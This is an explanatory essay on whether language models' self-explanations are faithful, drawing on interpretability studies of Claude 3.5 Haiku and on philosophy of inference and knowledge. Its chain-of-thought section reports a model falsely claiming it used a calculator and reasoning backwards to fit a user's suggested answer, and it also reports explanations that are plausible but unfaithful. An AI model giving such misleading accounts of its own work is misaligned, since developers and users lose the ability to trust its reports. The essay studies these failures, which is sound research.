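# Do language models' self-explanations reflect genuine reasoning or knowledge?

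## What a self-explanation is and how a model produces one

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A self-explanation is the model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer or acted as it did. Models usually give one when a user asks the reason for an answer. Developers use self-explanations to find faults in a model's behaviour, and users read them to decide whether to trust an answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that these uses assume a causal link between the computation that produced the answer and the one that produced the explanation. Researchers disagree about how often such a link exists. Philosophers also ask whether a model whose account happened to be accurate would thereby know its own reasons.

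### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A simple addition problem shows how much a model's explanation can differ from the process it describes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, worked out 36 + 59. A model's internal activity consists of unlabelled numbers, so they first built a substitute network that approximately reproduces those numbers using 30 million "features". Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others and drew a diagram of the computation.

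That diagram shows two parallel pathways, one that approximates the sum and one that computes its last digit exactly. In the first, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the second, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding something that ends in exactly 9. This leads to a kind of lookup-table entry, "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". Combining the results of the two pathways gives 95.

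The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, Claude replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method.

Claude's reply is partly right. The model does combine a 6 and a 9 and keep the 5. But the traced pathways contain no step for carrying a one or adding the tens digits, because the model estimates the size of the total.

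Lindsey and colleagues could have missed a carrying step, because their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes capture only a small part of what the model does. The evidence for the pathways they did find is stronger. The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active when the model was completing a journal citation and had to predict the year 1995 from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998, matching the change in the last digit that their diagram implied.

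They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written, and nobody had written down the two-pathway method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the model had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such hints and developed its own strategies.

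### How a model generates text

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how a model generates text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next one, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the most likely next token is probably "be". The model adds one token to the end of the text, then runs again on the longer text. It writes a self-explanation the same way, with no separate routine for explaining.

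The model passes its input through a stack of layers before scoring the next token. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. In the first layer the list encodes little more than the token at that position, and by the last layer the model can compute its prediction from it. These numbers and the others the layers compute are the model's activations, and the features in the addition case are patterns in them.

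Some layers work only within a single position, while attention layers move information between positions. In each attention layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value" at every position. It compares a later position with the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value to take in. To avoid recomputing the keys and values, the model stores them in the KV cache, as *Cartridges* (2025) describes, and adds to it with every new token.

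*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that new tokens do not change the activations at any earlier position. The model sets the attention score for any later position to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of exp(−∞) = 0. So when a user asks "why?", the computation behind the answer is already over, and the traces it left in the cache are unchanged.

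### What happens when someone asks why

When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the model predicts the text that comes after the question, with the earlier conversation as context. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, the model picks option (X) in a multiple-choice test, and the prompt then continues "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The model produces the explanation in a new computation that takes the answer as given. For some of the measurements, Eftekharizadeh assigned the answer instead of using the model's own choice.

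New tokens get information from earlier ones only through the cache. The cache reflects what the words were, and it can also hold things the model worked out while processing them. A model could write a fluent explanation from the words alone, because 36, 59 and 95 all appear in the text and its training data contains many explanations of addition. An explanation could instead draw on the stored working, and several experiments bear on whether models can produce one that does.

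Stored activations can affect later tokens. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model condenses blocks of its own reasoning into short summaries, after which it can no longer see the originals. The keys and values of each summary were computed while the original was still visible. Recomputing them from the summaries alone, with the wording unchanged, lowered accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 66.1 to 50.8 percent, because the stored activations contained information that the text did not.

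A model can sometimes also report on what is in its cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as death or love, to a 32-billion-parameter open model while it processed the first turn of a conversation whose wording they had fixed beforehand. They then removed the pattern, so that any trace of it could remain only in the cache, and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The model assigned "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document explaining how information travels through the cache, this rose to 39.9 percent, compared with 0.8 percent when the researchers had injected nothing.

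But models often fail to use information they have stored. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, gave models sentences such as "Box F has the needle", followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. They then hid the descriptions and asked what was in a box. The instruction names no item, so the answer had to come from what the model had stored while reading the instruction. Three ordinary models recovered at most 6 percent of the items. With a small add-on trained to read the same stored activations, they recovered 75 to 100 percent.

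A companion test with program code is closer to what happens when a model is asked to explain itself. Wu and Shomali replaced the stored activations for an operation with those from a run on different values, but left the original values visible. The untrained model recalculated the result from the visible values in 82 percent of its answers and returned the stored result in 1.3 percent. The models were small, the tasks were artificial, and the stored items were values rather than reasons. Still, when a model is asked how it got 95 from 36 and 59, both numbers are visible to it, and starting again from them may be easiest.

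A model may also have information that it can't put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic divided the activation pattern for a concept into two parts: directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, which account for only 6 to 7 percent of the pattern's variance, and everything else. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered, they replaced one part of the pattern with the same part of the pattern for another sport. The substitute appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 percent of trials when they replaced the first part, and in 5 percent when they replaced the second. If the rough estimate in the addition case is stored mostly in the second part, the model might use it to add but be unable to mention it.

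A model can draw on its earlier computation when it explains an answer, but nothing in its design guarantees that it does. The transcript alone can't settle whether it did. When an explanation omits a known influence on the answer, Eftekharizadeh observes, the explaining computation may have had no contact with that influence, or it may have used it without naming it, and the text would look the same. Eftekharizadeh searched inside four models, using a planted hint as the known influence, and found causal access "not established", which is weaker than showing that it is absent.

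### Three kinds of account

People read at least three kinds of model output as reports on how the model works, and evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to the others.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Developers now train the most advanced models to write one before they reply. Since every token becomes input for the next, the written steps can do part of the work, and Millière and Buckner note that models can solve step-by-step problems this way that are beyond them in a single pass. An account given later has no such chance to shape the answer. Having the chance is not the same as taking it, though. Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

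- Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model really did go by way of the square root of 64, as it wrote.
- Asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no sign of any calculation.
- Given the same cosine problem along with an answer the user claimed to have worked out by hand, it reasoned backwards. The suggested answer was 4 and the last step was to multiply by 5, so the model wrote 0.8 as its intermediate result. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the "calculation" changed to match.

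An after-the-fact explanation is one the model writes once the answer already exists, like Claude's reply about carrying the one, so it cannot have influenced the answer. It may come only a few tokens later. A prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, asks for a single reply with the answer in the first field and the explanation in the second. A chain of thought can also be after-the-fact in substance, even though it comes before the stated answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a test in which researchers cut a chain short and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model had probably settled on the answer before writing the rest.

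Other self-explanations are answers to questions about the model's internal states, where the model has no earlier answer to justify. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, for example, asked about a concept they had injected into the model. Experimenters can check these answers because they created the state in question. But the answers are limited as evidence about ordinary explanations, because noticing an injected concept is a different task from saying which considerations led to an answer, and a model could be good at the first and very bad at the second.

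### Faithfulness and plausibility

Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. The second definition assumes that the model reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. A more neutral definition of faithfulness is the degree to which a self-explanation matches the process that produced the answer, whether or not that process was reasoning. Plausibility is then how far the explanation convinces a human reader, even if it is unfaithful.

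Agarwal and colleagues reproduce an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. A model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option (B) was "plausible", the model chose it and explained that throw-ins are common in football and a player like Silva could well take one. When the options were swapped, it chose (B) again, which was now "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might well accept it, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

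An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. If Claude had explained its sum by saying "I put the total at about 92, and a 6 plus a 9 ends in 5, so 95," the explanation would closely match the traced pathways, but most teachers would take it for a guess.

Training favours plausible explanations. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using human ratings, which Agarwal and colleagues argue reward whatever sounds coherent to the rater. Raters can judge how an explanation reads but usually cannot check it against the model's activations. Researchers can partly test an explanation without looking inside the model by checking it for consistency. If a model names certain words as important to its prediction, it should be unable to make the same prediction without them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied checks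 of this sort and got results that varied with the model, the task and the form of explanation, so general claims about self-explanations need some care. When three models judged whether a text was positive or negative, the most faithful form of explanation was different for each.

### Reasoning, self-knowledge and usefulness

The addition case raises three questions, and settling one leaves the others open.

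Whether the model reasoned when it added 36 and 59 depends on what counts as reasoning. It reached 95 by combining an estimate with a lookup table, which makes sense as a way of adding. On a demanding view such as the philosopher Paul Boghossian's, inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion and drawing the conclusion for that reason, and the model's steps may not meet that standard. Millière and Buckner also describe looser accounts, on which general procedures operating on structured internal representations could be enough.

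An accurate explanation would not prove that a model knows its reasons. Suppose a second model actually adds by carrying, and learned to explain addition from the same textbooks as Claude. It would give the same explanation as Claude, and the explanation would be true, but only because the model happened to use the textbook method.

How useful the account is depends on who wants it and for what. Claude's reply gives a child learning to add a sound method. But it would mislead an engineer trying to find out why the model gets certain sums wrong, who would look for a fault in a carrying step that, as far as anyone has found, the model does not perform.

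## What would make an explanation an account of reasoning

When Claude explained how it got 95, it listed steps and presented the answer as following from them. An explanation like this is an account of reasoning only if the model reasoned its way to the answer and the explanation describes that reasoning. Philosophers have mostly worked on what reasoning is, and nearly all their examples are people. They often call it inference, which means drawing a further belief from beliefs one already has.

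### Inference and mere causation

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Inference requires more than the conclusion coming after the premises, since thoughts often follow one another without being inferred. It also requires more than the premises causing the conclusion. Suppose a man's belief that he sees his friend Aline makes him drop his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but he did not infer the second from the first.

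One thought can directly cause another without any inference, so the roundabout route of the cause can't be the whole problem. For example, a habitually depressed man might think "I am having so much fun", which directly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. According to Boghossian, this isn't inference because the man does not regard his having fun as support for the second thought.

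The taking condition therefore requires a thinker who infers a conclusion to take the premises to support it, and to draw it because of that. The premises don't have to be true or actually support the conclusion, because people who reason badly are still reasoning. The condition covers only reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, although such reasoning can be as quick and easy as the thought about the rain. It does not cover the automatic processing by which someone sees that one object is further away than another.

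Boghossian's main argument is that reasoning is something people do to work out what follows from their beliefs, and he finds it hard to make sense of this unless they take their premises to support their conclusions. He adds that this condition explains some otherwise puzzling facts. A mathematician is troubled to learn that her premises only make her conclusion likely, while a scientist may not be, and the difference seems to lie in how each took the premises to bear on the conclusion. It also seems impossible for ordinary people to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, however irrational they are willing to be, because without a proof they can't take the axioms to support it.

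Boghossian's *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019) relies more on responsibility. People criticise one another for reasoning badly, but not for the associations that occur to them or for being fooled by optical illusions. Boghossian denies that a creature would be reasoning if it were simply wired to make a transition, even one from the axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem, because it need not approve of the step. The same doubt arises about a language model, since training can install a transition whether or not anything in the model represents one thing as supporting another.

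### The regress

The most obvious way to understand taking is as a belief that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that adding this belief to the premises starts a regress. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades it to accept an extra premise, that if the original premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and then another.

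The same thing happens with the rain:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

By the taking condition, the thinker needs a belief T₁, that (1) and (2) support (3). If she uses T₁ as a premise, her inference now runs from (1), (2) and T₁ to (3). But the condition applies to every inference, including this one, so she needs T₂, that (1), (2) and T₁ support (3). In general, she needs

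Tₙ₊₁: (1), (2), T₁, …, Tₙ together support (3)

for every n. Nobody can work through an infinite list of premises, so nobody could ever conclude that the streets are wet.

One way out is to treat the belief as a background belief, which makes the inference possible but isn't one of its premises. Boghossian doesn't think this works. To tell a background belief from a premise, we have to know what makes a conclusion rest on one belief and not another, and a theory of inference was supposed to explain that. The belief also needs its own justification. If that has to come from inference, the thinker could never make a first justified inference, because it would depend on an earlier one.

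Taking could instead be an intuition, in which it seems to the thinker that the premises support the conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, notes that Boghossian adopted this view in 2018. An intuition needs no justification, so this view avoids the problem of justifying the taking. But if it seems to the thinker that P supports Q, and she believes P, she still has to get from there to Q, which looks like another inference. Boghossian replied that a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left can act on that intention without inferring anything. Smithies thinks the player does make an unconscious inference, because he has to combine his intention with the belief that the ball is coming to his left.

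Defenders of the condition disagree about whether an intuition can satisfy it. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, imagines a man who believes that demons mark people's faces with spots and that those people soon die. He sees spots that are actually a sign of advanced disease and concludes that the person will die soon. It seems to him that the spots support his conclusion, and they do, yet his belief is unjustified. Valaris concludes that taking evidence to support a conclusion must be a state that can be rational or irrational, which rules out intuitions.

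Before he turned to intuitions, Boghossian tried to explain taking as rule-following. Someone who follows the rule "answer every email at once" treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so following a rule of inference might amount to taking. But following a rule seems to require recognising that it applies and concluding that one must do what it requires, which is itself an inference. Boghossian ended up treating rule-following as a basic notion that can't be analysed further. Without an analysis of taking, researchers don't know what to look for in a model's activations, so they can't show whether the model meets the condition.

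Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, proposes something easier to look for, a feeling of certainty or uncertainty. In some experiments, people and animals earn rewards for correctly classifying images as dense or sparse and get a time-out for mistakes. When they can also skip an image, they mostly skip the borderline ones, which suggests that such a feeling guides them. Melis thinks a similar feeling may accompany the steps of an inference and prompt the thinker to go ahead or hold back. Because the feeling is not a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it adds no premise and starts no regress. But it does less than Boghossian wanted taking to do, because it is the same kind of feeling in deductive and inductive inferences.

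### Inference without taking

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) argue that the case for the condition is too weak to justify accepting these problems. They reject, among others, the argument from the depressed man. Adding a belief about support would not guarantee that he was inferring, since that belief could also cause his conclusion in the wrong way, as Boghossian himself admits. A full theory of inference must specify the right way, and McHugh and Way think that once it does, there is nothing left for taking to explain.

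McHugh and Way also consider that it would be odd to infer from your horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of this. Supporters of the condition can say that such a person has contradictory beliefs, because inferring involves believing that the horoscope is evidence. McHugh and Way reply that it is equally odd to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Contradictory beliefs can't explain this second case, because every belief would then have to come with another belief that there is a reason for it, and everyone would need infinitely many beliefs. They conclude that both cases are simply very irrational.

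McHugh and Way keep a weaker claim, the commitment condition. Someone who infers treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, in the sense that her inference is defensible only if they do support it. She doesn't need to have any thought about support. They don't say that this is all there is to inference, and they leave a positive theory of inference for other work.

Smithies relies more on examples. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" knows who is there, and it's hard to see how she could know it except by inference, although she has no concept of support. An adult may go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that he will. Toddlers act for reasons even though nobody holds them responsible for their actions, so the fact that nobody blames them for reasoning badly doesn't show that they can't reason.

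On Smithies's account, inference requires one belief to depend causally on another in the right way, and the beliefs must belong to the thinker, not just to some part of her brain. Smithies doubts that anyone can define "the right way" in simpler terms. His view is less demanding than Boghossian's, but both leave a central notion unanalysed.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, offer a definition that experiments could test. A transition from one mental state to another is an inference, they propose, if it meets three requirements:

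- Both states are made of parts in a definite structure, as a sentence is and a picture is not.
- A rule built into the system's architecture leads from states with the first structure to states with the second.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the transition.

For example, someone who thinks "Bertha is a brown cow" will go on to think "Bertha is a cow" if her mind has a rule that leads from "X is an A N" to "X is an N", where A is any adjective and N any noun. The rule works whatever the words are about. Her mind follows it without representing it, so Carroll's regress never starts. A rule counts as built in if the system would always follow it unless something at a lower level, such as a memory limit or brain damage, interfered. A system can therefore make mistakes despite having the rule, or perform well without it.

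They cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process, but flashing q instead did not make p easier to process. One would expect this result if the people were following a rule of logic, because a mere association between p and q should have worked in both directions.

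Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish inference from association by what changes each. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But an association between two things weakens only when they repeatedly appear separately. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) apply a test of this kind to language models and conclude that if the models think at all, they only associate.

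Other accounts draw a less sharp line. Gottlieb and colleagues describe one by Cameron Buckner, in which inference is a refined form of association. His example is a group of lions that don't usually hunt giraffes but have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. The lions judge a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones, without applying a formal rule. *Language and Thought* (2025) sets a standard based on performance alone, under which a system can reason if it regularly makes fairly good inferences across a wide range of subjects and does not just repeat what it has memorised.

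### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom understands reasons in terms of what speakers owe one another. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad sets out this view, drawing mainly on Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), and tries it on a language model. On this view, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment that others can hold her to. She is also committed to whatever follows from her claim together with her other commitments, whether or not she notices. If one commitment conflicts with another, she can lose her entitlement to it and must defend, repair or withdraw it. Giving a reason for a claim means making another claim that can entitle her to it.

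In November 2025 Muhammad asked a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It favoured regulation over a ban, partly because such products can give "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found that these products make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim and make a ban easier to defend. But it never said that the claim about comfort was wrong, and discussed only what would follow "if the data showed" serious harm. Muhammad concludes that the model described how its view would change but did not change it.

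This is weak evidence because it comes from a single conversation. Muhammad had also only stipulated the studies, so a careful person might well have answered conditionally too. A fairer test would give the model real evidence against a claim it had made, then check whether its later answers still relied on that claim.

Brandom's standard concerns how well a speaker can defend a claim, not how she came to make it. A lawyer can defend a verdict with excellent arguments she thought of only afterwards. A model could likewise do very well by this standard while giving reasons that played no part in producing its answer.

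### Good reasons, causes and operative reasons

A good reason for an answer is a consideration that supports it. A cause of an answer is anything that helped produce it. The operative reason is the consideration the answer is based on, whether or not it is a good one.

Many causes are not reasons. Smithies borrows the example of a man called Wilt, whose brain malfunctions so that his belief that the lettuce has wilted makes him believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The wilted lettuce is not his reason for believing this. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can be the same sort of cause for a language model, since it can change the model's answer without supporting it.

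A good reason for a belief can cause that belief by accident. In an example that Melis adapts, Sam learns that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams played each other that day, so Barcelona's win is a good reason for her conclusion. But Sam dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything. Her belief about Barcelona caused the conclusion, but whether it supported the conclusion made no difference to her.

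Boghossian argues that a consideration isn't someone's reason simply because she would mention it if asked. What people say later can't make it true that a consideration led them to their conclusion, though it may be very good evidence that it did. What they say can also be wrong, since, as Smithies points out, people sometimes act for one reason while believing that they acted for another. So a good reason that a model gives for its answer after the fact isn't necessarily the operative reason.

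Whether a model reasoned is therefore a separate question from whether its explanation reports what it did. The table uses a loose standard of reasoning that includes combining an estimate with a last digit but excludes recalling a memorised answer.

| | Explanation matches what produced the answer | Explanation does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reasoned** | A model estimates the total, looks up the last digit, and says so. | Claude estimates the total and looks up the last digit, but says it carried the 1. |
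| **Model did not reason** | A model has memorised that 36 + 59 is 95, and says it remembered the answer. | A model has memorised that 36 + 59 is 95, but says it carried the 1. |

A stricter standard could move Claude's sum to the bottom row, but Claude's explanation of it would still be inaccurate. The explanation that the model remembered the answer is faithful, but it is not an account of reasoning, because the model did not reason.

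### Applying the standards

The standards differ in what they require of Claude's sum and of a written chain of thought. Suppose someone asks a model whether a museum is open, and it writes: "The museum closes on Mondays. Today is Monday. So the museum is closed."

To meet the taking condition, the model would have to take the two facts to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Boghossian treats words like "so" and "therefore" as signs of taking, while McHugh and Way reply that "so" may only mark that someone is making an inference. The word is even weaker evidence in a model, since "so" is a likely next token after two sentences like these. To show that the model meets the condition, researchers would need to find an internal state that represents the support and show that the model no longer draws the conclusion when they remove that state. Boghossian would also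 require the model to reason consciously and voluntarily. The features that Lindsey and colleagues described for the sum represent digits and rough sizes, and none of them represents support, though their method could have missed one that does. Boghossian would probably class the whole computation with automatic visual processing.

Claude's sum meets the commitment condition much better. The only whole number that ends in 5 and lies within five of 92 is 95, so the estimate and the last digit support the answer, and the model uses them as support. To check this, researchers need to know what the intermediate results are and how the model combines them. But a pocket calculator might also meet the condition, which is a good reason not to treat it as a full definition of inference.

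On Smithies's account, the facts that matter are causal. There is some causal evidence for the sum, because replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" changed the last digit that Claude predicted in a related task. For the museum, researchers could change "Monday" to "Tuesday" in the model's text and let the model continue. If it still wrote that the museum was closed, the sentence about the day was probably not part of its operative reason. If the conclusion changed, that would show that it depended on the day, but an association rather than reasoning could produce the same result. Smithies would also require the states involved to be beliefs of the model as a whole, and it is disputed whether models have beliefs.

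The sum probably fails Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test. They say that a built-in step from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not be an inference, because it depends on what the thoughts are about rather than on their form. The lookup from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "ends in 5" seems to be a step of this kind. The museum case is more likely to pass, because its conclusion follows from the form of its premises. The model would still have to make the same step with any subject matter, including invented words, and do so because of how its internal representations are structured. Good answers alone would not establish this, so researchers would also need evidence from the activations.

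Buckner's account is easier to satisfy because it lets judgements based on similarity count as reasoning. The estimate that 36 plus 59 is "near 92" could qualify if the model reaches it by treating the problem like others it has encountered. In the museum example, the model would have to recognise a familiar kind of situation and adjust when a relevant detail changed. The performance standard in *Language and Thought* requires good answers on many subjects and some assurance that the model had not memorised them. A single example, such as the sum or the museum, therefore can't meet it, though applying the standard doesn't require facts about activations.

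Applying Brandom's standard requires a record of how the model responds to challenges. If the user says that the museum opens on public holidays and that today is one, the model should withdraw its conclusion or explain why it still holds, and its later answers should be consistent with that response. In the addition example, Claude made two claims that need different defences. It can defend its answer, 95, by adding the ones and carrying the 1, even though it didn't get the answer that way. But correct arithmetic doesn't support its other claim, that it got the answer by carrying the 1. If someone showed it the traced pathways, it would have to challenge that evidence or withdraw the claim.

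## What would make it knowledge of the model's own reasons

An explanation can describe a model's reasoning accurately and still be a lucky guess. Philosophers generally agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, but they disagree about what else a true belief needs to count as knowledge. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, quote a standard list of requirements: the person must believe the claim, it must be true, and the belief must be justified or well founded.

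### Belief, truth and luck

Suppose a model advises doctors on whether to admit people with pneumonia. It recommends admitting an 82-year-old woman, and when a doctor asks why, it replies, "I relied on the patient's age." When researchers change her age to 35 and leave the rest of her notes the same, the model recommends sending her home, so it did rely on her age. But they also find that the model gives this explanation for every elderly patient, including those it would admit at any age, so it would have said the same about this woman even if her age had made no difference.

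The claim is true, but it is less clear that the model believes it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper, cites Herrmann and Levinstein's argument that a single statement isn't enough to attribute a belief to a model. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Researchers could, for example, rephrase the question or ask what the model would recommend for a 35-year-old with the same symptoms. If it recommends admitting her too, that answer contradicts its explanation.

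The model could justify its claim by pointing out that pneumonia is more dangerous for older people. That makes age a good reason to admit her, but the model's answer may not have been based on it.

Some philosophers require reliability instead of justification, meaning that the belief must come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If age makes no difference for many elderly patients, the model's habit of naming it is unreliable. But in a hospital where age nearly always determines the recommendation, the same habit would nearly always produce a true explanation. The model would then pass, even though its explanations still wouldn't depend on how it had reached each recommendation. A stricter test requires that the model would have explained itself differently if age had made no difference. The model fails this test because it would still have named age.

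A justified belief can also fall short of knowledge if it is true only by luck. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is actually a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the same field. His belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows it.

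### Attempts to define knowledge for models

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They count a model as believing a claim p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. The first definition uses a stronger notion, which they write as belief⁺. A model believes⁺ p if:

- it believes p;
- it believes every q that follows from p;
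- it believes no q that implies not-p.

The table applies the five definitions to the claim about the patient's age.

| A model knows a claim if | "I relied on the patient's age" |
|---|---|
| The claim is true and the model believes⁺ it. | Passes only if the model's other beliefs fit, such as what it would recommend for a younger patient. |
| The claim is true, and the model believes it and has a justification. | Passes if any plausible rationale will do, but not if the rationale must show that age was the operative reason. |
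| The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank". | Nobody has identified such a store. If it includes everything the model asserts, the claim passes trivially. |
| The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth. | Fails, because the model would have named age anyway. |
| The belief is probably true and supports relevant, correct predictions. | Passes for this patient, but fails if the predictions must cover patients the model would admit at any age. |

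Whether a model knows an ordinary fact also depends on the definition. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So the model did not know this fact under the first definition, but it did under the second, because it could give a correct step-by-step justification, and under the last, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time.

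The second test is harder to apply to self-explanations. Anyone can check what Llama-3 wrote about platypuses against a textbook. To check the reasons a model gives for its own answer, researchers need evidence about what produced that answer, because more text from the same model can't confirm them.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. The definition based on aiming at the truth drew the most agreement, from 62 percent of philosophers and 57 percent of computer scientists. Only 11 percent of philosophers thought language models know things now, compared with 34 percent of computer scientists. More thought models could know things in theory, including 24 percent of philosophers and 55 percent of computer scientists. These answers are from 2024 and concern knowledge in general, not a model's knowledge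 of itself.

Yildirim and Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A model has "instrumental knowledge" if it can perform a wide enough range of tasks successfully. "Worldly knowledge" requires a world model, an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of things. They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it gave the right answer ten times out of ten. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The change of words should not have affected a system that was working out how the objects would behave.

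The same distinction could apply to self-explanations. A model with only instrumental knowledge could give explanations that satisfy doctors, while one with the equivalent of worldly knowledge would base its explanations on a representation of how it makes its recommendations. Some critics think even the term "instrumental knowledge" credits models with too much. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report Goddu and colleagues' view that models "don't know anything" in the human sense, and that saying otherwise misleads people about what the technology can do.

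### The stockings experiment

*Telling more than we can know* (1977) provides the best-known evidence against the impression that people know their own reasons better than anyone else does. In an experiment disguised as a consumer survey, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost.

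People gave reasons such as the knit, weave or sheerness of the stockings, and nobody mentioned their position. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers weren't sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers may habitually put off choosing until they have seen everything.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people asked for their reasons use widely shared theories to judge what would plausibly have caused such a decision, rather than looking back at how they decided. If so, observers should be able to explain people's judgements as well as the people themselves can.

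Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a fictional job application. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee at her interview. The subjects read the file, judged the applicant, and said how much each detail had affected their judgements. Observers who had not seen the file estimated the same effects from a brief description of the details. For judgements of intelligence, the subjects' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' at 0.98. For how much they liked the applicant, the subjects' estimates correlated at −0.31, and the observers' were about as inaccurate.

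So people can give highly accurate explanations even if they have no special access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. The model in the hospital would fail this test, because a doctor who had never seen its workings would also guess that it had relied on age.

One reason for caution is that the correlations compare group averages across only five details, so they could hide individuals who understood themselves better than observers did. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that people in the stockings experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would have an effect were no better than their subjects'.

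### What philosophers conclude from confabulation

Philosophers call the shoppers' answers confabulation, which means giving a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that is not drawn from the real causes. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, Keeling (2018) considers several explanations of why people confabulate.

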